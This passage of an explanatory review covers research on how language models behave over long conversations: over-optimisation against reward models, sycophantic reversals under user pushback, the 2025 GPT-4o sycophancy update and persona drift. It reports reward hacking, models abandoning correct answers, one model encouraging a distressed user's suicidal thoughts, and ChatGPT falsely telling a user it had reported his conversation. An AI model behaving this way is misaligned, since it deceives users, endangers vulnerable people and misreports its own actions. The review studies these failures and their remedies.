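In mathematics, the change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second rose by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to 4.4, and 14.4 of those points came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. In programming, the model also fixed many more errors, with the share of problems going from wrong to right rising from 7.9% to 15.2%.

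Users often say that an answer is wrong, even if they can't say why. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after single-turn reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and counted how many different answers each gave over several turns of such feedback. After training, the share of distinct answers fell in every case, from 78.0% to 65.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.0% to 15.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. When a model they had trained themselves gave five wrong answers in a row, all five were the same in about 70% of cases.

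They explain this by the way such training concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model ignores the feedback, the chance that two attempts give the same answer is

Σ q(y)²,

where q(y) is the probability of answer y. With four equally likely answers this is 25%. If one answer has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, it is 82%. Preference training can't be the cause here, because the reward came from an automatic check. The loss of variety is a likely cause, and ending each episode after one answer means the model never learns to use the feedback.

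One remedy is to continue the training episode after a wrong answer. The model sees a message such as "Try again" and gets up to five attempts in all. The reward shrinks with each extra turn, and repeating an answer incurs a penalty. With this training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 88.5% of mathematics problems within five attempts, compared with 79.7% after single-turn training.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the same model's score rose from 66.8% to 85.2%. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeats a rejected option is certain to be right by the fourth attempt. Much of the gain could therefore come from elimination rather than better reasoning. The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

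*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model less influenced by its earlier replies. It rewards correct answers and also gives a higher score to replies that the original model would have been likely to write if it had received all the user's information in one message, without its earlier attempts. The method relies on the single-message answers being better, so it trains on cases selected because they are.

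### Reasoning models and agents

Models trained to reason before they answer do much better on both tests of their own errors. In the running-total task, Qwen3's reasoning models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. In *Self-Correction Bench*, reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The model also doesn't see its reasoning from earlier turns, so it may work out each new step more independently.

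Tsui's results suggest a third possibility: reasoning models have seen many corrections in training. DeepSeek fine-tuned two Llama models on 600,000 reasoning examples, and their blind spots were 84% smaller on average than those of the ordinary versions. Training on text that contains corrections may therefore be enough, even if the model that wrote the text learned to correct itself through reinforcement learning.

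However, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as other models when Laban and colleagues spread tasks over several turns. A model can recompute a sum more easily than it can abandon a plan based on a wrong guess about what the user wants.

Agents have more opportunity to learn recovery, since their training can include long attempts in which a failed action has visible consequences. Indirect evidence suggests that the best agents now recover well. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in a set of unfamiliar games. It could hardly have done this without quickly correcting wrong ideas about the rules, although the test doesn't measure recovery separately.

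GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests and 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. Hiding earlier reasoning is evidently not a good general policy, though it may have protected Qwen3 in the running-total task.

Developers can also add a recovery mechanism outside the agent. In *ReIn* (2026), a separate module checks each turn for known types of error and, when it finds one, inserts a recovery plan into the agent's reasoning. The agent doesn't have to notice these errors itself, but the module can detect only the types that developers have anticipated.

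Noticing a mistake is hardest when nothing signals a failure, as in much open-ended work. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models by the standards Epoch applies to its staff, and the best models averaged 65%. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six recent models met the standard for employees.

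Poor recovery could partly explain the low scores. A mediocre research plan produces no error message, so the model has to detect on its own that the plan needs more work, and training on checkable outcomes may give it little practice at that. But the low scores could also come from a lack of skill, and comparing finished models can't show what role training played.

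## When reply scores keep rising and conversations get worse

Reward hacking tends to increase the longer a policy trains against a reward model. Past some point, the score can keep rising while the replies get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. This problem is especially easy to miss in a conversation, because the fault may lie in a pattern across many replies that each look fine.

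### The over-optimisation curve

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of replies, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then trained a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. The gain in gold score followed

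R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the reward model (this β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty). The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β. Setting that to zero puts the peak at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. The gain peaks at 1.36, when d is about 2.7 and the KL divergence is about 7.4. It falls to 0.98 at a divergence of 25 and to zero at about 55. If β is 0.4 instead, the gain peaks at 1.79, at a divergence of about 20. Larger reward models had roughly this effect in the experiments, lowering β while α stayed about the same.

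A KL penalty made training settle at a smaller distance from the starting model, much as stopping early would, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so quality never declines as the score rises. Quality declines only if the errors favour particular kinds of reply that training can then produce more of. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward model doesn't always produce this rise and fall.

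The 2022 experiments are dated, since they used GPT-3 models. The formula is only a fit to data, and it fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. But the general pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much a developer can gain from a given amount of preference data. The best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. This formula fitted their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model well, although the experiments selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model instead of training a new one. More data helps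 only slowly, since going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 11%.

### Training a counselling model one reply at a time

These gold models scored single replies. The experiment that comes closest to showing the effect on conversations is the counselling one by Baldo and colleagues, who trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B against a reward model built on clinical psychologists' preferences. At each of 200 training steps, Qwen wrote 16 alternative next replies for each of 32 conversations from a private collection of 10,000.

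To find out whether the counselling improved, they tested checkpoints on *MindEval*, a benchmark from Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025). One language model plays a patient with a detailed life history, the model under test plays the counsellor, and a third model reads the whole conversation and scores it from 1 to 6 on five criteria. In the original validation, the judge agreed with individual psychologists on which of two systems did better in 56% to 77% of cases, about as often as the psychologists agreed with one another (53% to 76%). All twelve models in the first round of tests averaged below 4, and their scores fell when conversations went from 20 messages to 40.

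When Baldo and colleagues trained on the reward model alone, the reward model's score rose throughout training. The MindEval score rose to 3.69, then fell to 3.37 by the final step. The same happened in creative writing with a different reward model and benchmark, where the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and ended at 54.8.

The decline was uneven. In the table, "late" means the average over checkpoints from steps 150 to 200, and the last column gives results from a second run, which used a remedy described below.

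| MindEval criterion | Reward model alone, best checkpoint | Reward model alone, late | With evolving penalties, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Natural communication | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
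| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

The benchmark's fifth criterion, "AI-specific communication quality", covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulaic structure. Its score fell by 0.77 points, which accounts for about half of the overall decline.

The comparison uses checkpoints from a single run, so this drop can be traced to a training step, which is rare in this field. It shows the effect of too much training against a reward model, but not that preference training is harmful in general. The first part of the run helped, and a developer could have kept the best checkpoint.

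### How a harmless habit becomes a problem

One simple pattern that spread was starting replies with "Okay". The model almost never did this before training, but by the end it did so in about 60% of its replies to a set of 1,000 new conversations.

A counsellor can start a reply with "Okay", but if six out of ten replies start that way, the patient may reasonably suspect that the counsellor isn't listening, because the word no longer responds to anything the patient said. A scorer that sees only one reply can't detect the repetition, so *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) requires repeated observations, or recurrence in a long conversation, before calling an expression a tic.

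A very slight preference is enough to produce such a habit. In theory, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where β is now the strength of the penalty. Suppose that starting with "Okay" adds 0.2 to the score of an otherwise identical reply. Raters would choose that reply 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. But if β is 0.04, training multiplies the odds of "Okay" by e⁵, or about 148, and a model that used it in 1% of replies will use it in 60%. The preference was for "Okay" in one reply, and nobody expressed a preference for hearing it six times.

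The conversation histories used in training also hide the problem. They come from a dataset, so they don't contain the policy's new habits, and each "Okay" looks like the first in its conversation.

Many other habits spread in the same way. By the end of training on the reward model alone, over 90% of replies showed at least one of 20 undesirable patterns identified by the researchers' method, and the average reply showed more than four. The patterns included asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length and offering a list of options. In one conversation, a patient said that the best part of his day had been ice cream with his wife after her dentist's appointment. The model praised the image, asked what she had been like "on that first date", and then asked whether he would rather talk about something else.

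Preference training can make a model ask too little, but here it made the model ask too many questions at a time, which is no better for finding out what the other person means.

Almost every story the model wrote ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also appeared in the model's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a reward model gave high scores to apologies and the policy apologised so much that training collapsed.

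Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, found a less obvious kind of repetition. They sorted what supporters do into ten tactics, such as validating feelings, giving advice or asking a question. When human supporters used a tactic, they used it again in their next reply 27% of the time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 did so 50% to 56% of the time in real conversations. When models repeated tactics more, users were less willing to talk to them again, though the correlation was modest (−0.29).

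Training two small Qwen3 models with a reward model for single counselling replies raised their rated empathy, but it also raised repetition, from 51% to 65% in one model and from 57% to 67% in the other. Replies grew from about 70 words to about 200.

Longer replies probably caused most of that extra repetition. After training, the smaller model used 6.4 of the ten tactics in an average reply. Even if it had picked them at random, a tactic from one reply would have had a 64% chance of appearing in the next. Adding a reward for differing from the previous reply reduced repetition to 51% and 42%, and empathy scores rose slightly further. But the models wrote each reply after a human supporter's earlier messages, so the test doesn't show how they would behave after several replies of their own.

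### Penalties that change during training

It would be hard to list every such habit in advance. Baldo and colleagues therefore look for them while training is under way. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies along with their reward scores and looks for flaws that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one new penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model then checks every reply against the list, and the reward becomes

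r(x, y) − 0.5 · n(x, y),

where n is the number of penalties that the reply triggers. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled replies trigger it any more.

With this method, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, a drop of 0.12 points, compared with 0.32 for the reward model alone. Even the final checkpoint scored higher than the best one from the run without penalties, so the penalties helped more than stopping that run early could have. Late in training, natural communication scored 3.66 with the penalties and 2.52 without them. The reward model's own score was slightly lower with the penalties (0.92 against 1.00).

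The penalties work only after a habit has appeared. In this run, "Okay" spread just as fast until the list included a penalty that covered it.

These results come from one base model and one run per condition. The counselling dataset and reward model are private, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly. The same company, Sword Health, developed the benchmark.

No people rated the conversations, either. Baldo and colleagues replaced the benchmark's validated patient and judge with a cheaper model, GLM 5.2, which also wrote the penalties. But they also had two other models judge the same conversations, and both sets of scores showed the same decline without penalties and an advantage of about half a point or more with them.

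The remedy and the test may partly overlap. The instructions for finding flaws list formulaic openings, templated structure, stacked questions and excessive length as typical examples, and the benchmark's communication criterion penalises much the same things. This overlap could exaggerate the benefit of the penalties, but it can't explain why the model got worse without them, which is the more important result.

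### Two repairs that did not work

If "Okay" is harmful only when repeated, it might help to include the policy's earlier replies in the reward model's input. Baldo and colleagues tried this by having the policy talk to a simulated patient for up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the policy's reward was the average of these scores. But the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing.

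The experiment doesn't establish why. The reward model may never have learned to penalise repetition, because its training conversations contained little of it. The policy also received one average reward for up to four replies, so it had little information about which replies had earned it.

Some habits may have responded to the change. In this setting, the penalty method found 13 patterns, which did not include filler openings such as "Okay" but still included stacked questions, menus of options and inflated praise. The reward was still an average of scores for single replies, so its failure is weak evidence about rewards based on the outcome of a conversation.

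They also tried to correct the reward model. They paired high-scoring replies that triggered none of the penalties with replies to the same messages that triggered at least one, and added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so training examples. They then trained a new reward model and a new policy, but the conversations still got worse after an initial improvement.

Most of the habits were new this time, though the model again stacked questions and wrote lengthy restatements. One new habit, ending conversations with a curt word or two, was the opposite of the old problem.

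One possible explanation, from Lamparth, Fein and colleagues' *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), is that removing one bias from a reward model leaves the policy under the same pressure to raise its score, so it may exploit another bias. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B with a length penalty, the average reply shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty had neither effect.

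They also prove that tests on a fixed set of replies can't reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere. In the counselling experiment, for example, the old and new reward models predicted preferences in held-out comparisons almost equally well (78.5% and 78.6%), but those figures didn't show which habits each would produce. To find out, a developer has to train a policy and look at its replies.

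### Whether raters still prefer longer replies

Length is the best-known trait that raters reward apart from quality, and sycophancy is another. Longer replies often contain more useful information, so preferring them isn't necessarily a mistake. But in a conversation, the user has to read every one. The psychologists who reviewed MindEval conversations complained about the amount of text, and when models had to keep each reply under four sentences, their average scores rose.

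People still preferred longer answers in 2026. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each turned the same base model into an assistant, and people compared the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant wrote which. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% when the lengths were within a factor of 1.2, and 81% when one answer was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

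Better models may write longer answers, so the researchers also estimated the effect of length after accounting for which models were competing and how they formatted their text. In the first round of voting, the remaining effect was small and could have been zero. It was clearer in the second round, where an answer one standard deviation longer, relative to the other, would win about 60% of the time if the two models were otherwise evenly matched. Using lists also helped answers win in both rounds.

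Between the rounds, each agent received the votes on its own model and trained it further. One model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its rating rose more than any other model's. Many of its earlier answers had been too short, so part of that gain was probably a real improvement. Another model's median fell from 519 tokens to 305 and it stayed near the top, which suggests that a good assistant doesn't need to be long-winded.

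People also differ in how much they value length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed ratings that 1,396 people gave in late 2023 and found that those who asked for shorter answers in their comments gave length less weight in their ratings. A reward model that pools everyone's ratings loses this distinction. In medicine, a preference for longer replies can conflict with more important qualities. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning replies in clinical comparisons were systematically longer, but often no better on the criteria that matter for safety.

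Some reward models no longer share the raters' preference for wordy answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using a concise and a wordy version of correct answers. An older model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, favoured concise answers and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

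AI judges are still susceptible to length bias, perhaps more so in conversations. In a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling a response's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 higher for single questions and 1.15 to 1.23 higher for conversations of four to eight turns. This bias is a reason to be cautious about any benchmark with an AI judge, including MindEval. But it probably doesn't explain the decline that Baldo and colleagues measured. Training on the reward model alone made replies longer, so a judge that favoured length would have made the decline look smaller than it was.

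## Keeping answers and behaviour steady under pushback and over long conversations

Some of the harms of sycophancy appear only in conversation. An assistant may answer a question correctly and then abandon the answer when the user objects, even if the objection contains no new fact or argument. Even when nobody disagrees with it, an assistant can gradually stop following its original instructions or behaving in its usual way, which researchers call drift.

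### How a preference for agreement gets into training

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons as a possible source of sycophancy. They described each pair of replies by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which one the rater chose. Other things being equal, raters somewhat favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs. They also favoured truthful replies, so the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

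If users are mostly right in such data, agreeing with them and telling the truth usually go together, so a reward model trained on the data may learn to reward agreement itself.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta measured how strong the preference is in three collections of comparisons. An AI grader rated each reply on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. The table gives percentages of comparisons.

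| Collection | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public site) | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 |

The preference for more agreeable replies is weak, and it is often strongest when agreement is appropriate, such as when the user has stated a fact correctly. The collections differ on wrong claims. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points and Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured it by 3.4, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from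 them.

That is fair as a description of raters, but training can turn a weak preference into a strong habit, as the "Okay" example showed. When two replies in Anthropic's data differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.355. By the same calculation as for "Okay", with β at 0.1, a model that gave way to a mistaken user 5% of the time before training would do so about 65% of the time afterwards. This assumes that the reward model attributes the whole difference to agreement and rewards agreement equally whether the user is right or wrong. A better reward model would do neither, so the real effect should be smaller.

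AI judges can introduce the same pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using judges whose rubrics either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the rubrics that played them down. This traces some sycophancy to this stage of training, but the effect is small, and the researchers had searched for values likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. Values chosen at random made the model more sycophantic in some cases and less in others.

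### Holding a right answer and accepting a right correction

In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on multiple-choice medical questions from American licensing exams (MedQA), Indian entrance exams (MedMCQA) and real cases in the JAMA medical journals. Their "stick-or-switch" method presents the options over several turns instead of all at once.

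The model first chooses between the right answer and one wrong option. If it chooses correctly, the next message offers another wrong option and asks whether it would like to stick to its original answer or switch. This continues until the model switches or the wrong options run out. The score after T turns is

C_T = the share of questions on which the model chose the right answer at every turn from 1 to T.

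A single wrong switch counts as failure, so a model that chooses correctly 90% of the time at each turn gets through four turns only 66% of the time.

In a second version, the researchers removed the right answer, so the model should start with "none of the above" and stick to it. A third version also starts with "none of the above", but then adds either the right answer or another wrong one to measure how often the model accepts each. The table gives percentages for the JAMA cases.

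| Model | Right answer, all options at once | Kept the right answer | Kept "none of the above" | Accepted a wrong suggestion | Accepted a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 76.2 | 49.0 | 20.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 52.5 | 19.2 | 53.0 | 94.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 61.3 | 60.2 | 19.2 | 46.9 | 88.2 |
| Llama-3.1 (70B) | 67.2 | 37.8 | 25.8 | 59.7 | 93.4 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 52.3 | 40.9 | 38.2 | 21.6 | 51.7 |
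| Qwen-3 (32B) | 60.7 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Average of 17 models | 52.5 | 38.9 | 19.8 | 47.7 | 70.6 |

Most models did worse when the options came one at a time. Average accuracy across the models fell by 13.5 to 17.3 points, depending on the question set. GPT-5.2 lost at most 2.5 points on any set.

Keeping to "none of the above" was harder, even for GPT-5.2. The paper reports that abstention fell by 32.4 points on MedQA compared with showing all the options at once. This figure is doubtful because the paper gives the same baselines for abstention as for accuracy for every model. Also, according to the text, some of these models abstained at or below chance when they saw all the options. The final abstention rates are low, and they don't depend on the baseline.

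The third version shows why stubbornness isn't a solution. A model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score in the first two versions, provided it started correctly, and would fail whenever the right answer arrived late. Suppose a share q of the suggestions are right, and a model accepts right suggestions with probability h and wrong ones with probability f. It ends up with the right response in a proportion

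qh + (1 − q)(1 − f)

of cases, whereas a model that never switches is right in a proportion 1 − q. Switching is therefore better when q is above f / (f + h). On the JAMA cases, this threshold is 18% for GPT-5.2 and 36% for GPT-4o. If a quarter of users' suggestions were right, GPT-5.2 would do better than a model that never changed its answer, and GPT-4o would do worse.

For Qwen-3 (32B), the threshold is 50%, because the model accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often. Guo and colleagues call this "blind switching" and write that most models other than GPT-5.2 tend towards it. But in their own figures, the average model accepted right suggestions 23 to 29 points more often than wrong ones, and only the larger Qwen-3 models and a few very small ones showed little or no difference.

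The Qwen-3 results may reflect chance rather than deference. The three larger models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, finished with almost the same scores, about 6% on MedQA and 13% on the other two sets. These are close to the odds of making four correct choices in a row by tossing a coin (6.25%) and three in a row (12.5%). The models had to answer without reasoning first, and something about this format may have caused the low scores.

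Real users also state opinions and give reasons, whereas the test's messages only offered an option to consider. Some models may have taken this as a hint that their answer was wrong. Guo and colleagues suspect that RLHF caused the lost accuracy, but they tested finished models, so they couldn't isolate its effect.

### Pressure on well-established facts

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference. The researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers to climate questions with increasing pressure (UN News, *AI gets climate science right*, Global Issues, 2026). A simulated user first disagreed, then claimed to be an expert, and finally presented fabricated evidence.

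Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that every model gave way on some answers under pressure, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. Some models endorsed false statements, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

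A user's objection is some evidence against an answer, since users object more often when an answer is wrong. Suppose they object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If an assistant is 90% sure of its answer, the odds in favour of it are 9 to 1, and an objection divides them by six, leaving 1.5 to 1. The assistant should then be only 60% sure, but it should still keep its answer. If it is 99.9% sure of an established fact, the same objection should lower its confidence only to about 99.4%. Repeating the objection adds little evidence, because the user would probably repeat it whether the answer was right or wrong.

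A bare objection is therefore a poor reason to abandon a textbook fact. A claim of expertise deserves more weight, but anyone can make one. Fabricated evidence is harder to judge, since a model without a search tool may not be able to check it. The early reversals are the clearest sign of sycophancy in these results.

Leona Verdadero, the lead author at UNESCO, attributes the behaviour to a design flaw, telling reporters that models are "incentivised to agree with their user" (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*). That may well be true, but UNESCO's tests, too, were of finished models.

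The overall figures may also hide large differences between models. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, notes that the report names only two of the 15 models in this experiment and gives no separate results for them. Illingworth tested three false claims with the same three kinds of pressure in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None of the assistants changed its answer at the first objection, and Claude and Gemini called the claims false throughout. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling them false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after the user claimed to be a climate scientist. The test was small and informal, but it suggests that some widely used assistants now resist simple disagreement fairly well.

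### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-documented case of training that made an assistant more sycophantic, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

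Soon after the episode, OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

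An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering reply's score by 0.3 and user ratings raise it by 0.5. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, flattery raises the combined score when w is above 0.375. Below that, the ratings weaken the penalty for flattery but don't change which reply scores higher. OpenAI didn't publish its actual weights.

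The problem got through several rounds of testing. OpenAI's offline tests, which check a model's abilities and behaviour before release, generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

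Users' ratings avoid one weakness of paid annotation, because the person rating the reply is the one who asked for it. But someone who has just received praise for a bad plan doesn't yet know how the plan will turn out, like the customers in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop. A trial that asks users which reply they prefer also collects their judgement before they know the outcome, so it can't serve as an independent check on the reward.

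This is stronger evidence about training than a comparison between different companies' models, because OpenAI could compare versions before and after one update. But it isn't a clean experiment, because several things changed at once. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment and published no measurements of how much the model's behaviour had changed or how much the ratings contributed.

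### Drift away from instructions and character

An assistant's behaviour can also change without pushback. One example is instruction drift, in which an assistant follows its standing instructions less closely as a conversation goes on. Developers usually give these instructions at the start, for example to speak only French or to play a particular character. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* that Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 followed such instructions noticeably less well within eight rounds of conversation. They attribute this partly to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. As the conversation grows, the original instructions receive a smaller share of it.

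Models can also lose their usual character. Developers train a language model to play a helpful assistant, but pretraining has already taught it to imitate many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

Researchers had each model play up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and recorded its internal activity as long lists of numbers called activations. They then subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average when the model was behaving normally. The result is a direction called the "Assistant Axis". A reply's position along it measures how closely the model's activity resembles its usual state.

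Next, the researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects for every pairing of model and simulated user. The models stayed close to their usual position when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. This pattern appeared with all three models and all three simulated users.

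Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the user's latest message than on the model's earlier position, so the movement doesn't seem to be a slow drift that continues regardless of what the user writes. The meaning of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If they are right, a model should move back when the user returns to an ordinary task. However, each message also depends on what came before, so the analysis can't completely separate the effect of the latest message from that of the history.

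Distance along the axis measures internal activity, and an unusual state isn't necessarily harmful. To test whether it leads to harmful replies, the researchers had Qwen 3 and the other models play a role in one turn, then gave them a harmful request in the next. Models that had moved further from their usual position complied more often, with a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since playing a demon led to more harmful replies than playing an angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

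In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B gradually moved away from its usual position and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues could reduce such behaviour without further training by limiting how far the activations move. Let h be the activations at some layer of the model, v the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ the position along it, and τ the lowest position allowed. The method replaces h with

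h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

If τ is 5, the method moves a position that has fallen to 3 back to 5 and leaves a position of 6 unchanged. Applied to several layers at once in Qwen and Llama, it cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

That figure was measured on prompts designed to make the model adopt a harmful character, using the settings that worked best. The evidence for ordinary conversations that drift is a handful of case studies, including the one with the distressed user. The method does show that the models' position along the axis influences what they write, rather than just correlating with it.

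### When safeguards weaken in very long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages over a long period. This acknowledgement is significant because OpenAI sees far more real conversations than outside researchers do. However, OpenAI gave no figures for how long a conversation has to be before this happens, or how often it does.

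Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined one such conversation in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Over about three weeks in May 2025, a Canadian man with no history of mental illness exchanged more than a million words with ChatGPT and became convinced that he had made a major mathematical discovery. Adler ran automatic classifiers, which OpenAI had helped develop, on a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages. They flagged more than 85% for unwavering agreement with the user. When the man realised something was wrong and asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, it replied that it had, though it had no way to do so.

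This single case shows that sycophancy in ChatGPT continued after OpenAI withdrew the April update, and that existing tools could have flagged the conversation. It doesn't show how common such conversations are, because it became known because it went badly. A high overall rate of agreement doesn't establish drift either. Agreement would have to increase as the conversation went on, and even then the cause could be what the user was writing rather than the conversation's length.

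### Rewarded agreement, long input or short training conversations

When an assistant gives way at the first objection, the best explanation is that its training rewarded agreement. A conversation of two or three turns is too short for length to matter much, and the GPT-4o update and the rubric experiment both link more sycophancy to changes in training. However, the measured preference for agreement is weak and the rubrics had only a small effect, so neither finding establishes that preference training causes most of this behaviour in current assistants.

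Long input alone doesn't seem to make models more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same 3,298 test messages, with different material placed before them. A user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Earlier conversation containing personal details also raised it, even when the details belonged to somebody else, whereas long analytical text slightly lowered it. What users reveal about themselves therefore appears to matter more than the amount of text. However, every model received the same material, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model that has already conceded a point tends to keep agreeing.

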